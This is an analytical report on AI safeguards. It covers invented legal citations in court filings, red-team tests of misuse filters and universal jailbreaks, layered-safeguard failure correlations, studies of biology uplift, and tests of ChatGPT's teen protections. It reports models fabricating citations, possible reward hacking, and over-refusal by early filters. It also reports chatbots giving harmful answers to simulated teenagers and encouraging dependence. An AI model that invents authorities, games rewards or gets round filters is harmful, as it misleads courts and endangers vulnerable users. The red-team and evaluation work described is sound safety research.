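Several of these factors have grown in real courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared federal civil cases before and after the release of ChatGPT. People without a lawyer brought an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before the release and 6,423 after it, a rise of 55%, while the number brought by lawyers fell by 3%. The study can't show that AI caused the increase. But people without lawyers already account for most of the recorded American cases of invented citations (885 of 1,492 in Vaquill's count), so growth in this group would probably raise the total even if nobody became more careless.

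The share of filings drafted with AI has grown too. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* adds that the estimate excludes debt-collection cases. The exact share is uncertain because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. To address this, the researchers calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database and others written before ChatGPT.

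Judges and opposing lawyers have also had three years of publicity to learn from, and Charlotin now receives referrals and uses automated tools to find cases. Both would raise the count even if what people file had not changed.

The decline in 2026 could likewise mean that more people check their citations, that models invent fewer, or that people catch fewer of the errors that remain. The last is plausible because false quotations and false statements of law are harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist, and the Fifth Circuit observed in February that the problem now often takes those forms (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

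Dividing recorded cases by all court cases doesn't give a useful error rate either. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports about 955 documented American cases out of roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. Most of those 40 million probably involved no AI-drafted brief, and nobody checked them all for invented citations. The right denominator is the number of AI-drafted filings that cite authorities, which nobody knows. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

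The count is also a poor measure of harm. In each recorded case somebody noticed the invented citation, usually before a court relied on it, and the damage was mostly wasted time and legal fees, or sometimes a client's lost claim. The most harmful errors would be invented precedents that nobody notices, since these could decide a case, but the database can't include them.

### How often models invent cases

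Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, directly measured how often models invent citations. The three Princeton researchers gave 92 prompts to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The prompts asked for legal documents like those that had got people into trouble in court. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in two databases, Westlaw and the free CourtListener. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if it belonged to a case with a different name.

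Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a rise that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

These rates are per citation, and a brief contains many. If inventions were independent, a brief with ten citations would contain at least one invented citation 12% of the time at the lowest rate and 49% of the time at GPT-5.1's rate. Inventions probably cluster in difficult briefs, so the true shares would be lower. But newer models put more citations in each document, which raises the chance that at least one is invented. They also cite less famous cases, which are harder for a reader to recognise as real or fake.

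The rise is good evidence that new models don't always invent fewer cases. It is weaker evidence about filings in late 2026, because GPT-5.1 is a year old and many lawyers use other products. It is also consistent with Charlotin's view that better models explain this year's decline, since he is referring to models released after the test.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that invented citations in legal answers rose sharply when the prompt asked for citations, partly because the models then cited more. People drafting briefs nearly always want citations, so tests with questions that don't ask for them may understate the risk.

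### Whether disclosure rules add anything

The main argument against disclosure rules is that a judge needs to know whether the citations are real, and a statement that the filer used AI doesn't show that. Rule 11 already makes filers responsible for their citations, whether or not they used AI.

Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. If a third of filings involve AI and everyone discloses honestly, a clerk who checks only those filings saves two-thirds of the work. Once nine in ten filings involve AI, the clerk saves only a tenth of it. Some law firms may be close to that point. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are mostly law students, said they used AI at work.

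Honest lawyers may not realise they have anything to disclose, because someone who thinks of AI as ChatGPT may not count a Westlaw search as using AI. Commercial legal research tools also get the law wrong. Vaquill found that roughly 30 to 40 of the 117 American cases involving lawyers that name a tool involve a product sold to lawyers.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn observes that the problem persists despite judges' orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Critics can add this to their case against the rules, but it proves little, because recorded cases can rise even when a rule works.

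The best case for keeping the rules is that they can warn people without lawyers. Liu and colleagues cite courts that found such people often don't know AI can invent cases. Few of them will have studied Rule 11, but all of them have to fill in the court's form. If the form warned about fake cases and asked whether they had looked up each citation, they would learn of the problem while they could still fix it. Asking only whether they used AI would not give them that warning.

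Certification also leaves less room for excuses than Rule 11's general wording, under which a lawyer can argue that trusting a reputable research tool was a reasonable inquiry. That argument is harder to make after signing a statement that somebody confirmed every case. Having to sign may also prompt a few people to check, though it won't stop those willing to sign without reading.

Disclosure could be more useful for research than for deterrence. If courts collected the answers, they could estimate how many filings involve AI, one of the numbers missing from the calculation of recorded cases. The estimate would be too low because some people would not admit to using AI.

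Certification seems worth the small burden it imposes, but disclosure alone probably does little. Nobody appears to have measured whether either requirement makes people check citations more often. Researchers could test this by comparing filings before judges with different rules, since many federal courts assign cases to judges at random.

Heavier fines are riskier. Liu and colleagues warn that people without lawyers may give up AI altogether if they face large penalties and have no reliable way to check citations. That would prevent some fake citations but also take drafting help away from people who can't afford a lawyer. It is unclear how much they would lose. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that appeared to be AI-drafted and 53.6% of the others. The AI-drafted ones were also no more likely to win, though people with weaker cases may have been more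 likely to use AI.

### Checking citations at filing

A court could also check citations itself when a document arrives, without relying on the filer's honesty. Companies already sell software for this. eCourtDate's *AI Detection* advertises a product that looks up the authorities cited in a filing and flags doubtful ones for a person to review. The nonprofit Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, offers free tools that filers can use.

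Liu and colleagues tested how well AI models can find errors in legal briefs. They took excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them, including invented cases, altered quotations and misdescribed rulings. They also added 300 model-written descriptions of rulings, most of them wrong. Several models with access to CourtListener and the web then searched for the errors in a test set of 390 excerpts.

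GPT-5 achieved a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. Recall is the share of the errors that the checker found. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of the checker's flags that were correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Those two scores imply that about 41% of the checker's flags were correct (its precision). For every 100 errors in the test, it found 84, missed 16 and raised about 120 false alarms. A few of those alarms may have been useful, because the checker also found more than ten mistakes that the briefs' human authors had made.

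In real filings, a larger share of the flags would be false. About a quarter of the citations in the full data set contained an error. If only one in 40 did, and the checker raised false alarms on sound citations at the same rate, about 19 in 20 flags would be false. A clerk who had to investigate every flag might soon start ignoring them.

Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 4.8 was more selective. Its precision was 76.1%, so about 24 in 100 flags were false, and its recall was 62.8%, so it missed about 37 in 100 errors. A court that wants to avoid accusing innocent filers would prefer this system, while a lawyer checking a draft might prefer GPT-5, because ruling out a false alarm takes only a few minutes.

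Some of the false alarms come from gaps in free legal databases rather than from poor reasoning. The test set contained 132 genuine citations that could not be found on CourtListener. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged two-thirds. Page references were also hard to check because the page numbers for many cases are available only from Westlaw and LexisNexis. GPT-5 found just 52.8% of the incorrect page references.

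Courts therefore shouldn't reject filings automatically. Someone who cites a real but obscure case could miss a deadline and lose, and people without a subscription to a commercial database would find it hardest to prove the software wrong. It would be safer to show the flags to the filer before submission and ask for a link or a copy of each case the software can't find. This would also catch honest mistakes before the other side spends time or money on them.

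Better public records would make people and software more accurate. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with judgments from all its courts, and one Canadian tribunal said that confirming a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". The United States has no single free equivalent. Liu and colleagues recommend opening access to case law, which would help people without lawyers, who appear most often in Charlotin's database.

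## Misuse filters tested by red teams

A lawyer would usually want a safeguard to catch an invented case, but misuse filters have to stop people who want the dangerous answer and will keep rewording a request until something works. Developers therefore pay red teams to attack their filters, and most of the evidence on filters comes from these attacks.

### How the filters work

In a well-protected product, a dangerous request has to get past three defences. An input classifier checks the request and can block it. If it doesn't, the model may refuse, as developers train it to do. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier checks the text as it appears and can stop the response partway through.

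In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic describe building filters of this kind. They began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The researchers then used a model without safety training to write many requests and answers of each kind, used software to translate and rephrase them, and trained the filters on the results. If a new danger emerges, the developers can edit the list and retrain the filters.

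The output classifier scores how likely the whole answer is to be harmful and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues set a limit on wrongful refusals, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks without exceeding that limit.

Their first prototype was set so cautiously that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too much for a commercial product. With better training and new thresholds, filters covering the same subjects refused about 1.74%. A version that covered only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to computing costs. Wrongful refusals rose more for people with legitimate questions about chemistry than for users in general.

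Better engineering can improve this trade-off but can't always remove it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that for some rules, no program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one. Some of these rules depend on what a text would do, such as how a program behaves when it runs. A filter that blocks everything forbidden by such a rule must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof doesn't establish how often a filter would make mistakes in practice, since users might never request those outputs. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies state which errors are acceptable, and how many.

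### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic first tested the chemical-weapons filters with 10,000 computer-generated attacks. With only the model's trained refusals to stop them, 86% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 4.4% when the filters were added.

The 86% comes from unusually good attacks, because Sharma and colleagues had removed those that failed against a model with no safety training. It therefore doesn't show that most attackers would succeed against an unfiltered model. They also tested a random sample of prompts written by human red-teamers who had attacked the prototype. Only 14% of these succeeded against a model with trained refusals alone. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. In both tests, the filters stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

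Every attack counts equally in these rates. Anthropic was more worried about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on nearly all dangerous questions in a subject. Someone attempting a complicated project needs many answers, and one reliable method could provide all of them.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to people who could get a model protected by a prototype filter to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. This is a strong result, but the filter also refused almost half of ordinary traffic.

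In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge to test filters for chemical-weapons questions. It reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past the filters on all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had added cash prizes on the third day, so the later successes may partly reflect how hard people were trying.

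The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in a real product it could have fixed weaknesses as people found them. But real attackers can take much longer than a week, and they don't report their successes to the company.

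*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes the successor. A first check, which needs little computation, uses signals from inside the model while it writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. According to Anthropic, the system adds roughly 1% to the computation required. When it ran on a month of real traffic without blocking anything, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those requests may have been dangerous, so the share of traffic it would wrongly refuse is probably a little lower.

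Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87% between its older system and the newer one, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% figure represents about 19 extra refusals in only 5,000 conversations, and it wasn't statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused 0.073% of traffic. Compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third.

The security results also look better than the data firmly support. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found no universal jailbreak and only one serious weakness, defined as a method that got answers to more than five of eight questions. The older system had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. If the new system were no better, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably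 stronger, but one test that found a single weakness can't establish by how much.

Results also depend on who does the testing, since a thousand hours of work by people of mixed ability can evidently miss jailbreaks that a few specialists find. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system either. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

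### Ten minutes and seven hours

The British government's AI Security Institute employs specialists of this kind and tests models from several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the specialists found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

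Bypassing some systems had become much harder, however. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. For another, released six months later, an expert had to develop a new method, which took more than seven hours. The widely repeated claim that the effort required rose 40-fold comes from this comparison.

The claim is true of those two models when an expert asks about biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. Two measurements can't establish an industry-wide trend, and the Institute doesn't name the models. It found much less progress on other subjects and in other products, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Tests by FAR.AI in 2026 also found large differences between companies.

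More capable models weren't necessarily better protected. In a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters more.

### Why filters miss the same attacks

The benefit of layering depends on whether the safeguards miss different attacks, so multiplying their failure rates can be misleading. For two filters that see the same attack, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

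share that passes both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of attacks that each filter misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get past both. This is halfway between the 1% that would get through if the failures were independent and the 10% if they were identical.

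Filters that work in different ways can still have correlated failures, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 attacks are easy and each of two filters misses 2% of them, while the other 100 are hard and each filter misses 82%. Each filter then misses 18 easy attacks and 82 hard ones, or 10% overall. Even if the filters fail independently within each group, about 68 attacks get past both, compared with the 10 predicted by multiplying their overall failure rates.

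Alotaibi and Ahmed looked for shared weaknesses in seven safeguards placed around two small open models from 2023. They ran attacks tailored to each safeguard and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through. Among the six safeguards other than the strongest, the correlation between any two was between 0.49 and 0.65. These correlations do not establish that the safeguards shared a weakness. When the researchers attacked one model twice with no safeguard, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly above that level.

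Some requests were easy to get answered whatever the defence, and accounting for this removed 71% of the correlation between the safeguards' failures. The safeguards may therefore share no particular weakness, but an operator still can't treat their failures as independent. Because the researchers tailored a separate attack to each safeguard, these correlations also don't measure how often the same prompt would get past two of them.

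Predictions based on testing safeguards separately were too optimistic about how they would perform in combination. In every comparison precise enough to judge, more attacks got through than predicted. The combined system also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

Most of the protection came from one safeguard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful content. It cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. In a second kind of attack, 19% of attempts got past the same safeguard. Both protected models are old and weak by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a modern product would perform. The results still support testing a company's safeguards together and against more than one kind of attacker.

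Adding a layer can still help, particularly if it uses different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of an ordinary classifier and a check on the model's internal signals overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. The internal check and a classifier together also stopped more attacks than either did alone.

### From attackers' effort to expected harm

Seven hours of expert work may be a serious or minor obstacle, depending on how often an attacker has to repeat it. If an attacker needs answers to 50 dangerous questions and one universal jailbreak works for all of them, the safeguards add seven hours to a project that may take months. If each question requires another seven hours, the safeguards add 350 hours, or almost nine weeks of full-time work. A novice would probably need much longer in both cases, unless somebody had already published a method.

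Clymer and colleagues build this reasoning into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. In their model, the expected harm in a year is:

expected harm = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

Safeguards affect the chance of success by making each attempt take longer. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers, in which 100 people make an attempt each year and anyone who puts in enough time has a 10% chance of succeeding:

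| | Weeks needed | People willing to spend that long | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 20 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Unprotected assistant | 10 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Protected assistant | 16 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Protected assistant, after someone publishes a universal jailbreak | 11 | 36 | 3.6 |

The safeguards prevent 2.4 successes a year until the jailbreak appears, and 0.4 a year afterwards. The result depends heavily on how determined the attackers are. If 35 people rather than 16 were willing to work for 16 weeks, the same safeguards would prevent only 0.5 successes, even without a published jailbreak. A red team can estimate the six weeks that the safeguards add, but not how many would-be attackers would give up.

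The argument covers only novices who spend at least two weeks on an attempt. It leaves out skilled attackers and harms that need only a few answers from the model. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a case like this is hard to make for harms of the second kind. A safeguard that adds an hour to each month of work will barely slow a scammer who wants one convincing email.

The estimate also depends on which questions the red team tries to get answered. In Anthropic's bounty programme, participants succeeded on the hardest of the ten questions in only four reports, and on the easiest in more than 30. A developer could make the same filter look strong or weak by choosing different questions.

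A developer can make its red team more capable than the novices it represents by hiring specialists and paying them well for success. But thousands of people may attack a popular product, and if one of them finds a jailbreak and shares it, many others can use it. The model doesn't account for this because it treats attempts as independent.

Clymer and colleagues would have the developer keep testing after release and watch for jailbreaks that other people publish or sell. In one of their simulations, risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that responded within one month would be in time. The three-month figure depends on the simulation's invented inputs and on the assumptions that attacks take a long time to prepare and that the developer hears about the jailbreak soon after it appears.

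The model also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. A well-known safeguard might discourage some people from trying, especially if they fear losing their account or being reported to the police. News of a jailbreak, or of a much more capable language model, might encourage others. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

Some of the model's simplifications lead it to underestimate what safeguards do. It counts only the time they add, but a bypass can also make the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two bypasses to a language model taking a difficult science test, its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A novice who can't tell good instructions from bad ones might waste weeks on the bad ones. However, the universal jailbreaks that the British testers found caused little loss of accuracy, so a developer can't rely on bypasses to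 make answers worse.

Sharma and colleagues offer a rougher calculation. They imagine an attacker working on a project with many steps, who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, a figure based on their most successful red-teamer. In the simplest version, the chance of getting detailed answers for ten steps in a row is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. They conclude that filters could make success many times less likely, though they stress that the model is only an illustration.

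This repeats the mistake of multiplying the failure rates of several filters. Someone who finds a method that works on one step is more likely to succeed on the next. They can also try again after a failure, or look for the missing answer in a textbook or another model. The true reduction is probably much smaller than the calculated one.

Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and some false assumptions, although a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. It is mainly useful for showing which numbers a developer still needs before claiming to have reduced harm, such as how much an unprotected language model helps a novice.

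### Do models help novices with biology?

Researchers tried to measure this in two studies published in February 2026, and the results appear to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Accuracy was about 5% for those with only the internet and over 17% for those who could also use models. Novices with models did better than experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores.

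The paper, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, describes this as 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is an odds ratio, and the accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. The design was also weaker than a full randomised trial, because the researchers randomly assigned only the 47 participants with a technical background. The other 10 alternated between working with and without models.

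*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work instead. The research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. The novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks chosen to represent skills that could be misused. Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

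The trial was too small to settle the question because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. The 95% confidence interval for the change in completion rate ran from a 76% reduction to a 162% increase. People with models tended to get further through the individual tasks. In a later analysis that pooled results across tasks, models raised the chance of completing the main sequence by an estimated one-third or so, but no effect and a doubling were both plausible.

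The two results are compatible if models help more with knowledge than with manual skill. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it. The AI Security Institute also found large benefits on written tasks, where novices with models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable laboratory plan. In its internal studies, participants who used the model more were more likely to succeed in the laboratory, but Hong and colleagues found no such pattern.

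These results matter for filters because a filter can't prevent more harm than the unprotected model would add. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed without a model. If a model raises the success rate by a third, even a perfect filter prevents fewer than two successes per 100 attempts. If the model more than doubles the rate, as the upper end of the pooled estimate allows, a perfect filter prevents about seven. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer models may raise the success rate more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

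Neither study shows how much filters hinder people. Active Site's participants used models with their safety classifiers switched off. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants given models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that current protections do little to reduce dangerous use.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The 89.6% comes from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, and people don't always mention a refusal, particularly if they can ask another company's model. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had placed under stricter safety rules. Many of the tasks were test questions that a biology student might reasonably ask, and a good filter should allow those. The finding does suggest that safeguards seldom hindered this kind of work. Measuring how much they hinder misuse would require comparing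 people using the same models with the filters on and off, which neither study did.

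## Protections for teenagers and people in crisis

Safeguards for teenagers and people in crisis have to protect the user, whereas a filter for questions about weapons protects other people from the user. When a 14-year-old asks a chatbot how to hurt herself, refusing to answer therefore isn't enough. The chatbot should also recognise that she is in trouble and steer her towards someone who can help.

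### What ChatGPT for Teens promises

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of filters, instructions and settings for accounts that appear to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, on 18 August 2026. It turns on automatically if users give an age in that range, or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18 from signals such as what they talk about and when they are active. Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers can turn it off by verifying their age through an outside service.

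OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) to reduce teenagers' exposure to harmful content on subjects such as self-harm, violence and eating disorders. It also promised that ChatGPT would not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts in "limited high-risk situations". The blogger Markus Brinsa explains in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that software flags conversations in which a teenager seems at risk of self-harm. A few trained reviewers at OpenAI then choose which cases to tell parents about. The alert doesn't include the conversation itself.

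Teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account get the other protections but no alerts, and most teenagers may be in this group. The American nonprofit Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, argues in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

### OpenAI's figures

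OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so if these shares haven't changed, they represent about 1.5 million and 700,000 people a week. The estimates cover all ages, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change them a lot because such conversations are rare.

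OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired responses by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, by 65% in those involving psychosis, mania and similar problems, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance on the chatbot. A response counted as undesired if it did not fully follow the company's own guidelines.

These reductions come from real conversations, but OpenAI did not publish the rate of undesired responses before or after the update. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of those 1.5 million people received one relevant response a week, about 50,000 undesired responses a week would remain in the first case and about 5,000 in the second.

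OpenAI tested its new model on difficult conversations, which it chose because they were likely to produce bad responses. Psychiatrists and psychologists from a network OpenAI had built graded about 1,800 responses. They found 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o on suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 39% fewer on psychosis and other severe symptoms. The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If half of the responses were undesired, random guesses would agree about half the time, so the grades are informative, but the clinicians still often disagreed.

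An automated grader found larger improvements than physicians did. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about severe symptoms such as psychosis, undesired responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. On suicide and self-harm, the drop was smaller, from 23% to 9%. The grader compared the new model with an earlier GPT-5 rather than with GPT-4o, which may explain some of the gap between its ratings and the physicians'. But OpenAI had also used the same guidelines to train the model and to measure its progress. In the Kenyan clinics, too, a model rated the improvement more highly than physicians did.

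Safeguards are particularly weak in long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had broken down in such conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It later introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the updates improved safe responses by 50% in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. This figure also lacks a baseline, so safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

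### A test before and after the launch

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with simulated teenagers shortly before the August launch and again afterwards. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each period. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded what ChatGPT offered.

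| Share of responses to the 201 prompts that... | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Recommended a specific kind of medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered a hotline, such a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

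The fall from 77% to 74% is a difference of about six responses and could easily be due to chance. The fall in the share of responses that named a hotline is harder to attribute to chance, and most of it came from a few subjects. That share dropped from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, where a hotline matters most.

Other changes were mixed. Responses became about half as long but harder to read. ChatGPT also largely stopped asking follow-up questions, which it had often used to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Still, clinical reviewers considered much of the advice sound, and some of it better than before the launch. In one sequence, ChatGPT refused to help a 13-year-old hide signs of an eating disorder and repeatedly told her to talk to her mother and see a doctor.

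Common Sense Media nevertheless rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT had missed the group's 95% standard for crisis response on three of the five most severe kinds of harm. The rating reflects how bad a failure could be as well as how often the testers saw one.

The testers used the same prompts each time, which strengthens the before-and-after comparison. But Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen version may not have caused the differences. The group also didn't measure how often its graders agreed.

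The limits on posing as a friend seem to have changed little. ChatGPT refused explicit romantic and sexual roleplay both before and after the launch. But when a tester mentioned that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same answer it had given before the launch.

Age estimation did worse. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote like young teenagers for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts on topics such as middle-school homework and locker combinations. ChatGPT never switched them to the teen version, even after they told it they were 13 and it acknowledged their age. The software may need more than a week of activity to estimate a user's age. Until then, a child who enters a false date of birth doesn't get the teen protections.

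### Tests with harder questions

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group known until this year as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tried to get dangerous information out of ChatGPT. According to Brinsa, in October 2026 it registered four free accounts to 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. Researchers used each account to ask the same 30 questions, each in a new conversation. Ten questions were about eating disorders, ten about substance abuse, and ten about suicide and self-harm.

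The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful (41%). They continued each of the other 71 conversations for up to 20 minutes, often claiming that they were asking for homework or a story, and got a harmful answer in 49 of them. In total, 98 of the 120 conversations produced a harmful answer (82%). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), ChatGPT wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old.

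OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the findings and argued that researchers don't apply this method consistently across AI products. That is a fair objection to using the 41% to rank ChatGPT against its competitors, but it doesn't change the fact that ChatGPT gave harmful answers. A better reason for caution is that the 120 answers came from only 30 questions. If one badly chosen question draws a harmful answer on all four accounts, it raises the percentage of harmful answers by more than three percentage points.

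The result also appears to conflict with Common Sense Media's finding a few weeks earlier that ChatGPT "did not directly facilitate" suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The groups probably asked ChatGPT for different things or defined harm differently. Some of the answers the Center judged harmful also included crisis resources, so a grader looking only for a referral would have passed them. The same clinicians could settle the disagreement by grading both sets of answers without knowing which group had collected each answer.

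The Center's result isn't a reliable measure of progress either. It is lower than the 53% of responses (638 of 1,200) that the group found harmful in an earlier test (Education Week, 2025), but the two tests had different designs.

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) of McGill University compared ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI in *Online Harms AI Audit*. They used AI systems to run 420 attacks in English and French, each a conversation of several turns. An attack succeeded if the chatbot produced the harmful content in full. Only some of the attacks concerned self-harm, because they covered six of the seven kinds of harm in a proposed Canadian law.

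Overall, 145 attacks succeeded (35%), but the rate varied widely by product. Attacks succeeded 67% of the time against Gemini's consumer app, 38% against ChatGPT and 5% against Meta AI. Only one of 60 attacks succeeded against a small Claude model, which the researchers tested through its developer interface. The overall rate therefore depends on which products the audit included, as well as on how safe each one is.

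Steel and colleagues also tried to measure how much protection a company's app adds to its model. Attacks on ChatGPT's model succeeded 62% of the time through the developer interface, compared with 38% in the app. But the app mostly used a different, smaller model, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or the added safeguards accounted for the gap. The evidence is clearer for Meta AI, because they could see its filter blocking requests before the model answered.

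### Why some parents got no alert

Common Sense Media's best-known finding is that no parent account received an alert when its testers posed as teenagers in crisis. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and played four teenagers, including Amara, a 14-year-old who has an abusive father and asks for help planning her death. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

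OpenAI responded that alerts can't arrive until two accounts have been linked for about three hours, and it added this to its help page. Common Sense Media checked its records, found that some of the accounts had been linked that long and others hadn't, and stood by its conclusion. Only the accounts that had been linked long enough are a fair test of the alerts, and the group doesn't say how many there were. The waiting period is also a weakness, because some parents will link accounts on the day they become worried.

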